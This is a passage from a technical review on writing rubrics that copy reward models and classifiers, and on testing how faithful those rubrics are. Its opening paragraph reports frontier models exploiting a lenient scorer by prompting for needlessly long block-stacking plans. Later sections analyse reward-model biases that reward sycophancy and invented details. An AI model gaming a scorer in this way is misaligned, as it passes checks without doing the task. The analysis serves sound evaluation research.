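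Using a more capable optimiser model may matter more than training one. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for another model. One task was to plan how to restack some blocks, and the scoring program accepted needlessly long plans. Two frontier models without this training, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, exploited this by writing prompts with instructions to put every block on the table first and rebuild from there. The small model never found this strategy, even after training on that task. A model writing a rubric to match a reward model would similarly have to find the reward model's quirks.

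Showing the optimiser model real answers also helps. Sodhi and colleagues don't describe exactly what ARGO's prompt contains, but one early rubric penalises citation placeholders that a search tool has left in the text. A model is more likely to notice that glitch in an answer than to think of it without seeing an example.

### Ordinary users and experts

Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on the two chat reward models mentioned earlier, the ordinary users' and the policy experts'.

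One of the best rubrics for the users' reward model has eight criteria. The first is relevance to the request, and the second is concrete deliverables, such as code, lists or names, which are "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Accuracy is fourth, and following explicit format instructions is last. The experts' rubric has six criteria. The first is giving exactly what the user asked for, at a proportionate length, and the second is accuracy. The other four cover format, natural writing, safety and remembering preferences the user expressed earlier.

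Both rubrics also include a list of the reward model's apparent biases, and the two conflict on several points:

| Situation | Users' rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|
| The question leaves something unclear | Guess, if the user hints that a guess is welcome | Ask one targeted question |
| The user asks for one thing | Add suggestions and alternatives | Give only that, with any extra tips short and at the end |
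| The user states a view | Accept it and sound confident | Avoid excessive validation |
| The facts are missing | Produce something concrete anyway | Refuse briefly instead of inventing details |

Sodhi and colleagues describe the users' preferences as mildly sycophantic. They warn that a chatbot trained on this reward model could confidently give people whatever they ask for while making up more of it, and that users would notice only if they checked closely.

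Some of these lines may reflect the judge more than the reward model. For example, strict wording may compensate for a lenient judge. The experts' rubric lists the judge's biases alongside "correction" strategies, so its line against menus of options may only offset the judge's bias towards them.

Sodhi and colleagues caution that the two groups had different conversations, which could also explain some of the contrast. If the experts saw more dangerous requests, for example, safety would come up more in their rubric even if both groups felt the same about it. A reward model can score any pair of answers, so this is easy to check by having both models score the same pairs and counting how often they disagree. If they disagree on 5% of pairs, their preferences barely differ on those conversations, however different the rubrics look. Running ARGO on the shared pairs, once for each reward model,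 would then give two rubrics that differ because of preferences or chance.

### How the rubrics changed during training

The experts' rubrics went through about 1,000 steps of training. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose sharply twice, and Sodhi and colleagues divide the run into three stages at those jumps.

| Steps | How the judge reaches a score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0–199 | Caps that override the other criteria | At most 3 overall for falsely claiming to have just looked something up, and at most 4 for using the wrong language |
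| 200–599 | Percentage weights | 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy, 15% for conciseness, 5% for safety |
| 600–999 | Mostly the judge's own weighing of the criteria | Few explicit caps or weights |

The rules of the first two stages required a lot of bookkeeping. In the second stage, the seven standard weights added up to 100%, but creative tasks had an eighth criterion worth another 10%. The judge was supposed to leave out criteria that didn't apply and rescale the rest. For a story to which all eight applied, the weight for fulfilling the task fell from 30% to 27.3%, or to 28.6% if safety didn't apply. Two further sets of adjustments covered creative and sensitive topics.

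Sodhi and colleagues think that accuracy rose because the early rules were brittle and easy to misapply. That is plausible, and it suggests starting with a simple scoring scheme instead of taking hundreds of steps to reach one. But they didn't test this explanation, and there are at least two others.

One possible problem is that caps describe a reward model poorly, even when the judge applies them perfectly. Suppose two answers are both in the wrong language, but one is much more helpful. A rubric that caps such answers at 4 could give both the same score, while the reward model may well score the more helpful one higher.

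The other explanation is that the criteria improved at the same time. The final rubric includes natural writing and memory of the user's preferences, which were not among the criteria from the second stage. Putting the old caps back into the final rubric would help tell these explanations apart. If agreement falls and the judge's reasoning shows it miscalculating, the rules were too hard to apply. If agreement falls even though the judge applies the caps correctly, the caps don't match how the reward model scores.

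The answer matters for anyone who uses a different judge, because a more capable judge might apply complicated rules correctly but couldn't fix a rule that misdescribes the reward model.

### A web page with broken buttons

Sodhi and colleagues also tried ARGO on a reward model that compares web pages and was trained on people's judgments of how pages look. The rubric put the most weight on content, layout and typography, and less on ease of use and reliability. In one example, the reward model chose the page with the stronger layout, although some of its buttons were broken.

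The raters were comparing appearance, so the reward model had learned more or less to score appearance. This becomes a problem when a company uses the scores to train a model that builds web pages, because people also want the buttons to work. Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding a second reward model, or some other measure, that focuses on whether the page works.

A single example can't show whether broken buttons affect this reward model's scores. They may lower a page's score by less than a better layout raises it, or they may have no effect. Repairing the buttons and scoring the page again would show which is true for that page. If the score stays the same on many such pages, the rubric's reliability criterion describes something the reward model doesn't use.

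The weight on content is also odd, because Sodhi and colleagues describe the two pages in each pair as having the same content and a different design. If the content is identical, both pages get the same score on any criterion about content, so that criterion never affects the choice. The search would then gain nothing from removing it or reducing its weight. So a criterion with a large weight doesn't necessarily decide many cases.

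### How good the match is

Sodhi and colleagues give two accuracy figures, 76% with the reward model's labels and 64% with the users' choices. They show the rest only in charts of the 50 best rubrics from each range of steps. If they picked those 50 with the same held-out pairs they used to measure accuracy, luck inflates the results. For example, if 1,000 rubrics all had a true agreement of 74%, and noise made their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top 50 would average about 78%.

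There is also no comparison with a search that uses less compute, so we can't tell how much the training contributed. ARGO's rubrics could improve because the optimiser model's weights change or because its prompt does. Sodhi and colleagues observed gains from different versions of the prompt even within the same range of steps. Repeating the four-step procedure without the third step, reinforcement learning, would show how much of the improvement depends on it.

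The closest available evidence is on classifying texts to match human labels. Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda (2025), in *PRL*, trained a model to write prompts for a second, fixed model. On seven tasks, such as judging film reviews and identifying news topics, they compared it with several search methods that only rewrite text. All the methods used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
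|---|---|
| Instructions written by people | 78.3% |
| ProTeGi's written criticism | 79.4% |
| Genetic search, which recombines prompts | 81.1% |
| PRL, best prompt from the end of training | 79.5% |
| PRL, best prompt from any point in training | 82.1% |

PRL was the best method overall, but it beat the genetic search by only a point. Almost all of its lead over ProTeGi came from testing prompts throughout training and keeping the best one. The reinforcement learning may still have produced a better set of prompts to choose from. Anyone copying this approach should save rubrics throughout training, since the last one may not be the best.

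Later in training, PRL's prompts began to include invented examples with labels, though nothing in the scoring specifically encouraged this. If ARGO's optimiser model did the same, its rubrics might match the reward model more closely but state fewer criteria, which would be unwelcome in a rubric.

On harder tasks, Singhal and colleagues found a larger advantage for training. Their small model's prompts beat those from GEPA and TextGrad, another method that uses written criticism, on two of three sets of reasoning problems. Both rivals used the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol as the optimiser. On the third set, the block puzzles with long plans no longer allowed, the small model's prompts reached 46.6%, against 50.8% for GEPA and 51.5% for TextGrad. None of these tasks involved copying a classifier, so the results show only that training sometimes beats rewriting.

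Sodhi and colleagues also do not report repeated runs, so the variation between runs of their method is unknown. In Batorski and colleagues' experiments, accuracy across three runs of PRL varied by 2.4 points on sorting questions by type and by 0.04 points on one set of film reviews. If a second run on the same reward model produced an equally accurate rubric without the line about minor inaccuracies, there would be less reason to trust that line. A criterion that appears in every one of five runs is more likely to describe the reward model.

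### Whether the biases are real

The rubrics name specific biases, but Sodhi and colleagues didn't test each one by changing answers and checking the reward model's scores. Plausible explanations often fail that test. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to name behaviours that could explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. A language model then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if the first change raised the score and the second lowered it. Across three open reward models, GPT-4o's explanations passed 35% to 38% of the time.

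He and colleagues then used the test results to train smaller models to write explanations, and these passed between 38% and 48% of the time. Imperfect rewriting may have caused some of the failures, but the rate is still low for explanations that GPT-4o wrote when it could see both answers.

ARGO's rubrics are partly protected against this problem because a rubric has to help the judge predict many decisions, not just explain one. But the protection applies to the rubric as a whole, so a false line can remain alongside several true ones if it does little harm to the judge's predictions.

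Wang and colleagues included a stricter check in their search for biases in Skywork's reward model. Three language models made minimal edits to answers, so that the two versions of each answer differed mainly in the feature under test. To count as a bias, a feature had to raise the reward model's score and make another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to prefer the answer. Seventeen candidates had passed the first rounds of testing, and ten of them passed again on new questions.

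One of their findings resembles the line about minor inaccuracies. When users asked about events that never happened, the reward model gave clearly higher scores to answers with invented details, while Claude preferred those answers only 16% of the time. This makes it more believable that OpenAI's reward model has a similar weakness, but the two reward models are different and were trained on different data.

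The line could be tested directly with four versions of each answer: concrete and correct, concrete with a small error, general and correct, and general with a small error. If the line is right, the reward model should score the concrete answer with an error above the general, correct one. The gap between the two concrete versions would show how much the error lowers the score. If there is no gap, the reward model isn't penalising the error, which is a worse problem than the rubric suggests.

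### One rubric for every kind of conversation

ARGO produces one rubric per domain. Sodhi and colleagues consider this too coarse where preferences vary a lot within a domain, and give sales reports and legal documents as an example. Wang and colleagues found such a case in Skywork's reward model, which favoured lists when users asked for a guide to an everyday task, but not across a broad mixture of questions. A single rubric for all chat would either leave out lists or be wrong about most conversations.

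Mixed data also makes it harder to train the optimiser model. Suppose users ask for instructions in half the conversations and for personal advice in the other half. A rubric that favours lists agrees with the reward model on 80% of the first kind and 70% of the second, and a rubric that favours prose does the reverse. Both average 75%, so they get the same reward in reinforcement learning, even though each is ten points better than the other on one kind of conversation.

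*p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect while training a model to write prompts. It split the variance in the prompts' scores into two parts. One is noise from random variation in the answers, which shrinks in proportion to 1/(KM), where K is the number of questions and M is the number of answers to each. The other is the true difference between prompts, which the training depends on. Adding questions reduces the noise but can also reduce the true difference, because questions that favour different prompts cancel out.

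Training on 30 competition maths problems barely changed accuracy on the following year's problems, which was 47.2% with training and 47.0% without. When Gao and colleagues trained on only the two problems where the candidate prompts' scores differed most, accuracy reached 54.0%. Using all 64 training examples worked better on a set of tasks with strict formatting instructions, where a good prompt tends to help on every example. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.5%, and GEPA reached a similar 39.1%.

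Grouping the conversations by topic and searching for a rubric for each group makes more sense here than picking a tiny subset, because two pairs of answers could hardly describe a reward model. The drawback is that ten topics need ten searches, and the same criterion may be worded differently in each of the ten rubrics. Sodhi and colleagues propose a rubric with a shared part and a part that depends on the question, but they haven't built one.

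### What training costs

Sodhi and colleagues don't report how much compute ARGO used, or how many rubrics and pairs it tested per step. With 8 rubrics per step, each tested on 100 pairs, 1,000 steps would take 800,000 judge calls, 16 times as many as comparing 50 rubrics on 1,000 cases.

Other projects give a rough idea of the scale:

- Singhal and colleagues tested 12,800 prompts on ten questions each, which means at least 128,000 answers. Each training run took five Nvidia B200 chips between 9 and 14 hours.
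- Batorski and colleagues used two older A100 chips for 48 hours per task, with small models. They acknowledge that this is more than lighter searches need.
- Gao and colleagues needed about 1,400 seconds per step just to score 16 prompts. At that pace, 1,000 steps would take 16 days, though a judge's verdict is usually shorter than the maths solutions in some of their tests.

In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, GEPA needed far fewer runs than reinforcement learning that trained the model doing the task. ARGO trains the model that writes the rubric, so the comparison doesn't show whether GEPA would also need fewer runs than ARGO.

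Training would be easier to justify if a trained optimiser model could be reused on the next reward model. Singhal and colleagues tested their trained models on logic problems not used in training. The resulting prompts reached between 53.0% and 54.4%, compared with 50.0% for the same model without training and 59.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, also untrained. GEPA reached 65.5%, but its search had used problems of that kind. So for a new reward model, it is sensible to start with a strong untrained optimiser model and a search like GEPA, and to consider training only if agreement stops improving well below the limit set by the judge's own consistency.

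## Learning separate rules and keeping the rubric short

A search that repairs a rubric one mistake at a time usually makes it longer. When the optimiser model is shown that Perspective flagged "I am a gay man", it adds a line. It adds a caveat for the next error, but it rarely has a reason to delete anything. In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this growth on seven tasks with known answers. They started GEPA from deliberately bad prompts averaging 214 characters, and it finished with prompts averaging 1,878. On questions that need facts from several documents, GEPA's prompt grew from 89 characters to 2,845. The paper's own method, also called ESPO, was about as accurate with a prompt of 1,008 characters.

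The extra text in GEPA's prompt for judging the sentiment of tweets includes separate reminders to watch for negation, consider emoji, double-check ambiguous cases and beware of rhetorical questions. Most of these reminders don't specify which label should follow. The judge got 68.6% of tweets right with this prompt. It got 74.8% right with ESPO's prompt, which was about 40% shorter and included an instruction to go by the intended meaning of sarcasm.

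Liu, Tang and colleagues blame three features of GEPA. First, it looks at only a few errors per round. They estimate that it needs about 15 rounds to encounter every common kind of error, and until then it writes rules that address symptoms. Second, it has only one way of editing a prompt. Third, in their setup it chose among about ten candidate prompts using 30 validation cases, where the standard error is around 8 percentage points, so a wordy prompt could easily win by luck. Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, also found that prompts often grew during the search without necessarily scoring better.

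A prompt's length alone can reduce accuracy. *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B became significantly less accurate on school maths once prompts exceeded 500 tokens. Current judges are probably less affected than this small model from 2024.

For someone copying a classifier, the bigger problem is that the rubric's lines start to depend on one another. Suppose a rubric flags insults "unless the target is a public figure", and a later line tells the judge to be stricter about public figures when the tone is hostile. Nobody can check either line alone, and changing one changes what the other does. An ordered list of rules has the same problem. The tenth rule applies only when the first nine don't, so a reader has to keep all ten in mind to know what it covers.

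### Rules that stand alone

The first stage of eXTC, the text classifier by Zhou and colleagues, avoids this by learning a *decision set*. This is an unordered set of rules, each with its own label. For any case, a rule either fires, which means that it predicts its label, or abstains. If no rule fires, the case gets a default label. With two labels, say "flag" and the default "allow", the prediction is

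f(x) = max(R₁(x), R₂(x), …, R_K(x))

where R_j(x) is 1 if rule j fires on case x and 0 if it abstains. A single firing rule is therefore enough to flag a comment. With three or more labels, rules for different labels can fire on the same case, and a fixed priority order among the labels decides.

Each call gives the judge only one rule and one case, so one can find out what "flag mentions of a sexual orientation" does by running that rule alone on 200 comments.

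#### Two kinds of repair

The search starts with no rules at all, so every case gets the default label. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 mini was the judge and GPT-5.4 mini the optimiser model, and the search went through 180 labelled cases in six batches. After each batch, it dealt with two kinds of error:

- **A rule fires and its label is wrong.** The optimiser model works out why the rule is too broad, proposes exceptions, and writes a narrower version.
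- **No rule fires and the default label is wrong.** The optimiser model describes the pattern that the rules missed in each such case, then writes new rules to cover these patterns.

Every rule has a trigger, a list of exceptions and some examples. One rule for checking statements about contracts applies when the contract requires the return or destruction of all confidential information, but according to the statement the recipient may keep some. Its exceptions include contracts that expressly allow backup or legal copies.

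A repaired rule joins the original in a growing pool of candidates, so a bad repair does no damage. A rule that was useless in the second round can still enter the rulebook in the sixth.

#### Choosing a few rules from the pool

After each batch, a program picks the set S of at most eight rules that maximises

F(S) − λ|S|/n

where F(S) is the macro-F1 on n validation cases, |S| is the number of rules and λ is the penalty. With λ = 1 and 400 validation cases, each rule costs 0.0025. That is very roughly what one more correct case is worth, so a rule has to fix more than about one case in 400 to earn its place.

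To see how the choice works, suppose a classifier flags the first three comments below and allows the other two, and the pool contains four rules for flagging.

| Comment | Classifier | A: insults | B: insults, except friendly teasing | C: mentions of a sexual orientation | D: swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're an idiot" | Flags | Fires | Fires | – | – |
| "I am a gay man" | Flags | – | – | Fires | – |
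| "What a load of crap" | Flags | – | – | – | Fires |
| "Damn, what a goal" | Allows | – | – | – | Fires |
| "You lucky idiot, congratulations!" | Allows | Fires | – | – | – |

Filling in the table takes 20 judge calls, one for each rule and comment. The program saves the answers and can then score any rulebook without calling the judge again. Here are six of the 16 possible ones, with a penalty of 0.0025 per rule:

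| Rulebook | Comments right | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2 of 5 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| A, C | 3 of 5 | 0.583 | 0.578 |
| B, C | 4 of 5 | 0.800 | 0.795 |
| A, B, C | 3 of 5 | 0.583 | 0.576 |
| B, C, D | 4 of 5 | 0.762 | 0.754 |
| A, B, C, D | 3 of 5 | 0.375 | 0.365 |

The best rulebook contains rules B and C. Rule D corrects the classification of one comment but makes another wrong, so it isn't worth including. Rule A undoes the exception in rule B, because A still fires on friendly teasing and one firing rule is enough. So the rules are independent in meaning but not entirely in effect. Anyone who adds an exception to one rule has to check that no other rule covers the same comments. The saved answers also show any such overlap.

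With a realistic pool of 40 rules, checking each rule on 400 validation cases takes 16,000 judge calls. The program can then use the saved answers to score any of the roughly 100 million possible rulebooks of up to eight rules. If the judge had to read each rulebook as a single prompt, every rulebook would need another 400 calls. Saving the answers makes the number of calls grow in proportion to the number of rules rather than the number of possible combinations. The program still doesn't try every combination. It builds rulebooks one rule at a time and keeps the 15 best at each size.

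The whole search cost $13 to $27 per task, compared with $8 to $10 for GEPA. The saved answers are valid only if the judge keeps applying one rule per call. If someone pastes the finished rulebook into a single prompt, the rules can interfere with one another, and agreement needs measuring again.

### How much the rulebooks could express

Zhou and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, a model decides whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. In the second, it predicts from peer reviews whether a conference accepted a paper. In the third, it predicts from a discharge summary whether a hospital readmitted the patient. The table shows macro-F1 on held-out cases. The fine-tuned classifier has 4 billion weights, all trained on the labels.

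| Task | Judge without rules | GEPA | Rulebook | Fine-tuned classifier | Rules in the rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.743 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.847 | 5 |
| Peer reviews | 0.789 | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.825 | 2 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.517 | 0.450 | 0.597 | 0.630 | 4 |

The rulebooks scored 0.03 to 0.06 below the fine-tuned classifier, but the search for them used 180 training and 400 validation cases, while the classifier trained on 7,191 to 8,552. Some of the gap may therefore come from less data rather than limits on what rules can express. On peer reviews, the rulebook improved on the judge without rules by an amount well within the noise, so nearly all of the performance there came from the judge itself. Rules may not help a weak judge at all. With a 4-billion-parameter model as the judge, the rulebooks lowered macro-F1 on contracts and peer reviews.

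GEPA's score on readmission is lower than that of the judge without any optimisation, but this is weak evidence about unstructured prompts in general. GEPA was maximising accuracy, and only 22% of the patients were readmitted. A prompt that never predicted readmission would get a macro-F1 of about 0.44 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. GEPA's balanced accuracy was 0.499, so its prompt probably predicted almost no readmissions.

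All three tasks use dataset labels: human annotations, conference decisions and actual readmissions. The results therefore measure how much of a task a few written rules can express, not how well the rules copy a trained classifier. The closest thing to a test of copying is in a later stage of eXTC, where Zhou and colleagues compared the rulebook with the small student model they had trained. The two gave the same label on 85% to 90% of test cases, but the student had been trained on reasoning that a teacher model wrote using the rulebook. An existing classifier such as Perspective wasn't trained this way, so its agreement with a rulebook could be much lower.

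If Perspective supplied the labels, new rules would come from comments that Perspective flags but no rule covers, and exceptions would come from comments that a rule covers but Perspective doesn't flag. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes software that can learn rules this way from the inputs and outputs of any existing model. The finished rules run as a program, without a judge, which removes the judge's randomness and bias. However, a program can detect the word "gay" much more easily than condescension.

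#### Few rules, many exceptions

The penalty in eXTC counts rules but ignores their length, so complexity can move into the exceptions. The rulebook for peer reviews has only two rules, but the first is about 400 words long, with five exceptions and five examples. Its label is "reject", but its name, "Positive-leaning Mixed Reviews Override Critique", describes the exceptions. Part of its trigger describes the judge's inclination to predict rejection because of negative phrases, rather than the reviews themselves. The judge may be able to apply this rule, but a person reading it to learn why papers get rejected would struggle.

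Penalising the number of words instead of the number of rules would discourage this. It also helps to have a language model rewrite each rule in plain words, and to keep the new version only if it gives the same verdicts. Promptimizer, a tool for personal content filters, lists positive and negative criteria separately, which makes them easier to follow.

#### When the classifier weighs things up

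Rules that fire or abstain suit a filter that reacts to particular features better than they suit a reward model, where helpfulness can outweigh a cold tone. *RLIE* (2025) keeps separate rules in plain language but fits a weight to each by logistic regression, and the weighted sum gives a probability. It also caps the number of rules and prompts the language model for new ones with the cases that the current combination gets most wrong.

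Weighted rules produce a probability, so they are useful for matching soft labels. However, a rule no longer determines the label on its own. If "mentions a sexual orientation" has a weight of 1.5, whether the comment is flagged also depends on which other rules apply. The rule's wording can still be tested separately, since the judge decides whether the rule applies without considering the weights.

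### Auto-Rubric: from one pair at a time to a core set

Auto-Rubric, the method in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), starts with pairs of chatbot answers and a label for the better one. It then alternates between two steps.

In the first step, Qwen3-32B reads a single pair and proposes criteria that would explain the label. A judge then applies the criteria to the same pair. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the judge picked the right answer for 86.1% of pairs with the initial criteria and 95.8% after revision. These figures overstate how good the criteria are, because the model is shown the label and the criteria have to fit only one pair. If the better answer happens to be longer, "prefer the more detailed answer" passes the test, whatever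 the real reason for the preference was.

The second step reduces the pile of criteria to a varied core set. A separate model turns each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The program then adds criteria one by one, each time taking the one that most increases the *coding rate*:

C = ½ ln det(I + EᵀE / (ε²k))

Here E contains the embeddings of the k criteria chosen so far, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. The rate measures how many different directions the embeddings cover. With embeddings of length 1, a single criterion has a rate of ½ ln 5, or 0.80. Adding a duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding a completely unrelated criterion raises it to ½ ln 9, or 1.10. As a result, near-duplicates such as "be clear" and "write clearly" are rarely both chosen.

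The process handles ten pairs at a time and stops when new pairs add almost nothing. On HelpSteer3, it stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria. A language model then arranged the criteria under five headings.

#### What the core set achieved

On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the rubric raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 74.4% to 80.9%. A trained reward model of the same size, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 78.2%. This is impressive for 70 pairs, but the judge took a majority of ten votes, and a Llama-based version of the Skywork model reached 86.5%. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that also turns preferences into written principles, averaged 84.5% over four benchmarks with the 8B judge, compared with 84.6% for Auto-Rubric. With the 32B judge, Auto-Rubric led by almost three points.

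With the 32B judge, choosing criteria by coding rate gave 82.3% accuracy on RewardBench 2, compared with 79.1% for choosing them at random.

Xie and colleagues also measured the coverage, precision and contribution of each of the five headings, which would be worth reporting for any rubric. *Coverage* is the share of held-out pairs on which judging by that heading alone gives a preference for one answer, *precision* is how often that preference is right, and *contribution* is how much accuracy falls when the heading is removed.

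| Heading | Coverage | Precision | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and consistency | 91.9% | 62.8% | 4.4 points |
| Following requirements | 85.9% | 59.2% | 3.7 points |
| Clarity and structure | 97.9% | 65.1% | 7.1 points |
| Full and coherent coverage | 97.2% | 65.9% | 4.8 points |
| Fidelity to story and context | 71.9% | 68.2% | 3.7 points |

Most people could have written these headings without seeing any data. They may well be what the annotators wanted, but they reveal nothing specific to this dataset. The coding rate may contribute to this, because it doesn't use the labels and rewards a criterion for differing from the others, whether or not it helps predict anyone's choices. It could also drop a criterion that matters. "Flag comments about sexual orientation" and "flag comments with the word *gay*" have similar embeddings, but an auditor may need to know the difference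 between them. eXTC chooses rules by their effect on the score, which is better suited to copying a classifier.

Repeating the whole process five times on different human-labelled pairs produced a different rubric each time but almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points or less on every benchmark.

GPT-4 labelled the pairs in UltraFeedback, one of the two sources, so learning a rubric from them is closer to copying a model than learning one from human labels. The UltraFeedback rubric did about as well on the benchmarks as the one learned from HelpSteer3. But the benchmarks have their own labels, so these results don't show how often the rubric agrees with GPT-4.

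### Simply limiting the length

A much simpler method is to tell the optimiser model how long the rubric may be. Liu, Tang and colleagues tested this on GEPA by asking for compact prompts and restricting their growth. The prompts became 38% shorter, and average accuracy hardly changed (71.0% against 70.9%). Accuracy fell by 4.2 points on questions that need several documents and rose by 2.4 points on tweets. These are single runs, and the limit was evidently not strict, since one prompt grew from 187 characters to 2,311 when the limit was supposed to be 1.2 times the starting length. Even so, the test suggests that more than a third of GEPA's text added very little to average accuracy.

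To control length, ESPO sorts all the errors into three to seven patterns before proposing any edits. It then sometimes asks the optimiser model to shorten the text by merging redundant rules without adding length, or by softening and removing rules that apply too often. This gave an average accuracy of 74.7% with prompts 47% shorter than GEPA's. Another option is to prune the optimised prompt after the search, as Biddulph and Carroll did.

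If the prompt contains labelled examples, they are the obvious thing to cut first. Even in *CAPO* (2025), which penalises long prompts, examples made up 66% of the prompt text on average.

### Plotting length against agreement

To set a penalty on length, somebody must decide in advance how much agreement to give up for each word saved. Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026) point out in *MO-CAPO* that users find this hard to choose. A penalty can also miss good compromises. Suppose three rubrics have 100, 300 and 500 words and kappas of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.70. The middle rubric can't win at any penalty per word, because a penalty small enough for it to beat the short rubric also makes the long rubric beat both. Yet a reader with a limit of 300 words would want the middle one.

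MO-CAPO instead returns a set of prompts where no prompt is both cheaper and more accurate than another. It measures cost as the price of running the prompt, including the price of the model's reply. For a rubric that people have to read, word count is a better measure.

A decision set makes such a plot easy to produce. For each number of rules from zero to eight, the program finds the best rulebook from the saved answers. An invented example might look like this:

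| Rules | Words | Kappa with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 450 | 0.68 |

The plot shows rubric length in words on the horizontal axis and kappa on the vertical axis. The point at zero words shows the judge's agreement without any rules. One horizontal line marks the kappa of a judge that sees 20 labelled examples and no rules, and another marks the limit set by the judge's own inconsistency. If the standard error is 0.03, the last four rules in this example add 250 words for a gain that may not be real, so the rulebook with four rules is the better choice for most readers.

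The program should use the validation set to choose the rulebooks, but the plot should show their kappas on fresh cases. Büssing and colleagues warn that a prompt that looks like a good compromise during the search can be worse than its neighbours on test data.

Any preference for short rubrics makes it harder to keep rules for a classifier's rare quirks. Suppose Perspective's reaction to neutral mentions of sexual orientation affects one comment in a thousand. Among 400 random validation comments, a rule for it would correct 0.4 predictions on average, too few to outweigh eXTC's penalty. The search would probably drop the rule, even though it is the one an auditor would most like to see.

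Adding more such comments to the validation set would help only with quirks that somebody already suspects. It is therefore also worth running the unusual rules that the search discarded on a large pool of comments, and listing those that are nearly always right in an appendix to the rubric. A rule that fires on 12 comments out of 10,000 and matches Perspective on all 12 belongs in the appendix, even though it adds almost nothing to kappa.

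## Testing whether the rubric reproduces the classifier

The search picks the rubric for its high agreement with the classifier on the validation cases, so that score is weak evidence that the rubric describes the classifier. Four further tests give better evidence, and each can catch a failure that the earlier ones miss.

| Test | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Agreement on held-out cases | The rubric won by luck, or contains details of the cases used to write it |
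| Agreement by class and by group | The rubric only made the judge stricter or more lenient, or it fails for one group |
| New kinds of input | The criteria work only on the kind of text used in the search |
| Pairs that differ in one feature | The judge makes the right decisions for the wrong reasons |

### Held-out cases and luck

Suppose 50 rubrics all have a true agreement of 85% with the classifier, and a program tests each on the same 500 validation cases. Each score has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500), or about 1.6 percentage points, so one rubric may score 83% and another 88% although neither is better. If the errors in the 50 scores were independent, the best score would be about 3.6 points too high on average. Because the rubrics share the same cases, an easy set of cases raises all the scores, and the overestimate is smaller. It is about 2.5 points if each pair of rubrics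 leads the judge to different verdicts on 12% of cases.

The remedy is to run only the chosen rubric on the held-out cases, and only once. Editing the rubric after seeing the result and testing it again on the same cases turns them into a second validation set. To test an edited rubric, researchers can have the classifier label a fresh set of cases.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how much of a gain carries over to new cases. Across 17 optimised prompts for tasks with known answers, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation cases and 5.2 points on test cases. The drop was largest on a legal task with only 25 validation cases, where the judge had to decide whether a statement was hearsay. Two models gained 12 and 20 points on validation, but on the 49 test cases one lost two points and the other gained two.

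For the model that lost two points, the new prompt fixed eight test cases and broke nine. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, the net change over 17 cases would have a standard deviation of √17, or about four cases, so a net loss of one could easily be chance. A comparison of the finished rubric with no rubric should report both fixes and breaks, as with single edits during the search.

#### Details that leak into the rubric

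The optimiser model reads individual errors, so it can copy details of those cases into the rubric. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tried to prevent this in *HALLMARK*, where they used GEPA to improve a prompt for spotting invented references in scientific papers. They told the optimiser model to describe failures only in general terms and banned it from copying author names, titles, citation keys or dataset statistics.

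The ban on statistics keeps lines such as "about one comment in ten should be flagged" out of the rubric. Such a line could raise agreement with Perspective on the test set, but it describes the sample rather than what Perspective reacts to.

Kim and colleagues didn't run GEPA without these restrictions, so it is unclear how much leakage the restrictions prevented. Even with them, balanced accuracy rose by 10.0 points on the validation cases but only 5.9 on the held-out ones. The starting prompt scored about 70% on both sets, so the held-out cases don't seem to have been harder. Gao and colleagues compared GEPA's prompts with those from their own method and concluded that GEPA had memorised its training examples.

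Leakage can raise accuracy greatly when the test cases themselves get into the search. In one experiment, Mitra and Mahmud deliberately showed test cases to the optimiser model, and accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them.

A simple text search catches obvious copying from the cases into the rubric. *AutoVerifier* (2026) compared 5,000 examples used to build a system for checking answers with 8,295 test examples. It found no exact or near-duplicates, and 0.80% overlap in five-word sequences. For a rubric, it makes sense to run the same search between the rubric's text and all the cases, delete any matching phrases, and measure agreement with the classifier again. The phrase "I am a gay man" can stay in a rubric for Perspective as an illustration if agreement doesn't depend on it.

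### The coin-flip study

A held-out score needs a baseline, and the obvious one is the judge's score with the plain starting prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, made this comparison for systems that use several prompts together. They ran six optimisation methods on four tasks, three times each, with Claude Haiku. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt scored below the unoptimised one, a rate they call "statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip".

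The results varied by task, which the average doesn't show. On the task that used HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers with human ratings, all six methods beat the starting prompt, by up to 6.8 points. If all 18 runs on this task beat it, about 65% of the runs on the other three tasks did worse than the starting prompt. Zhang and colleagues attribute the exception to output format. They say optimisation helped only where the model could produce a useful format but didn't do so by default, and that the top-scoring methods found the same structure.

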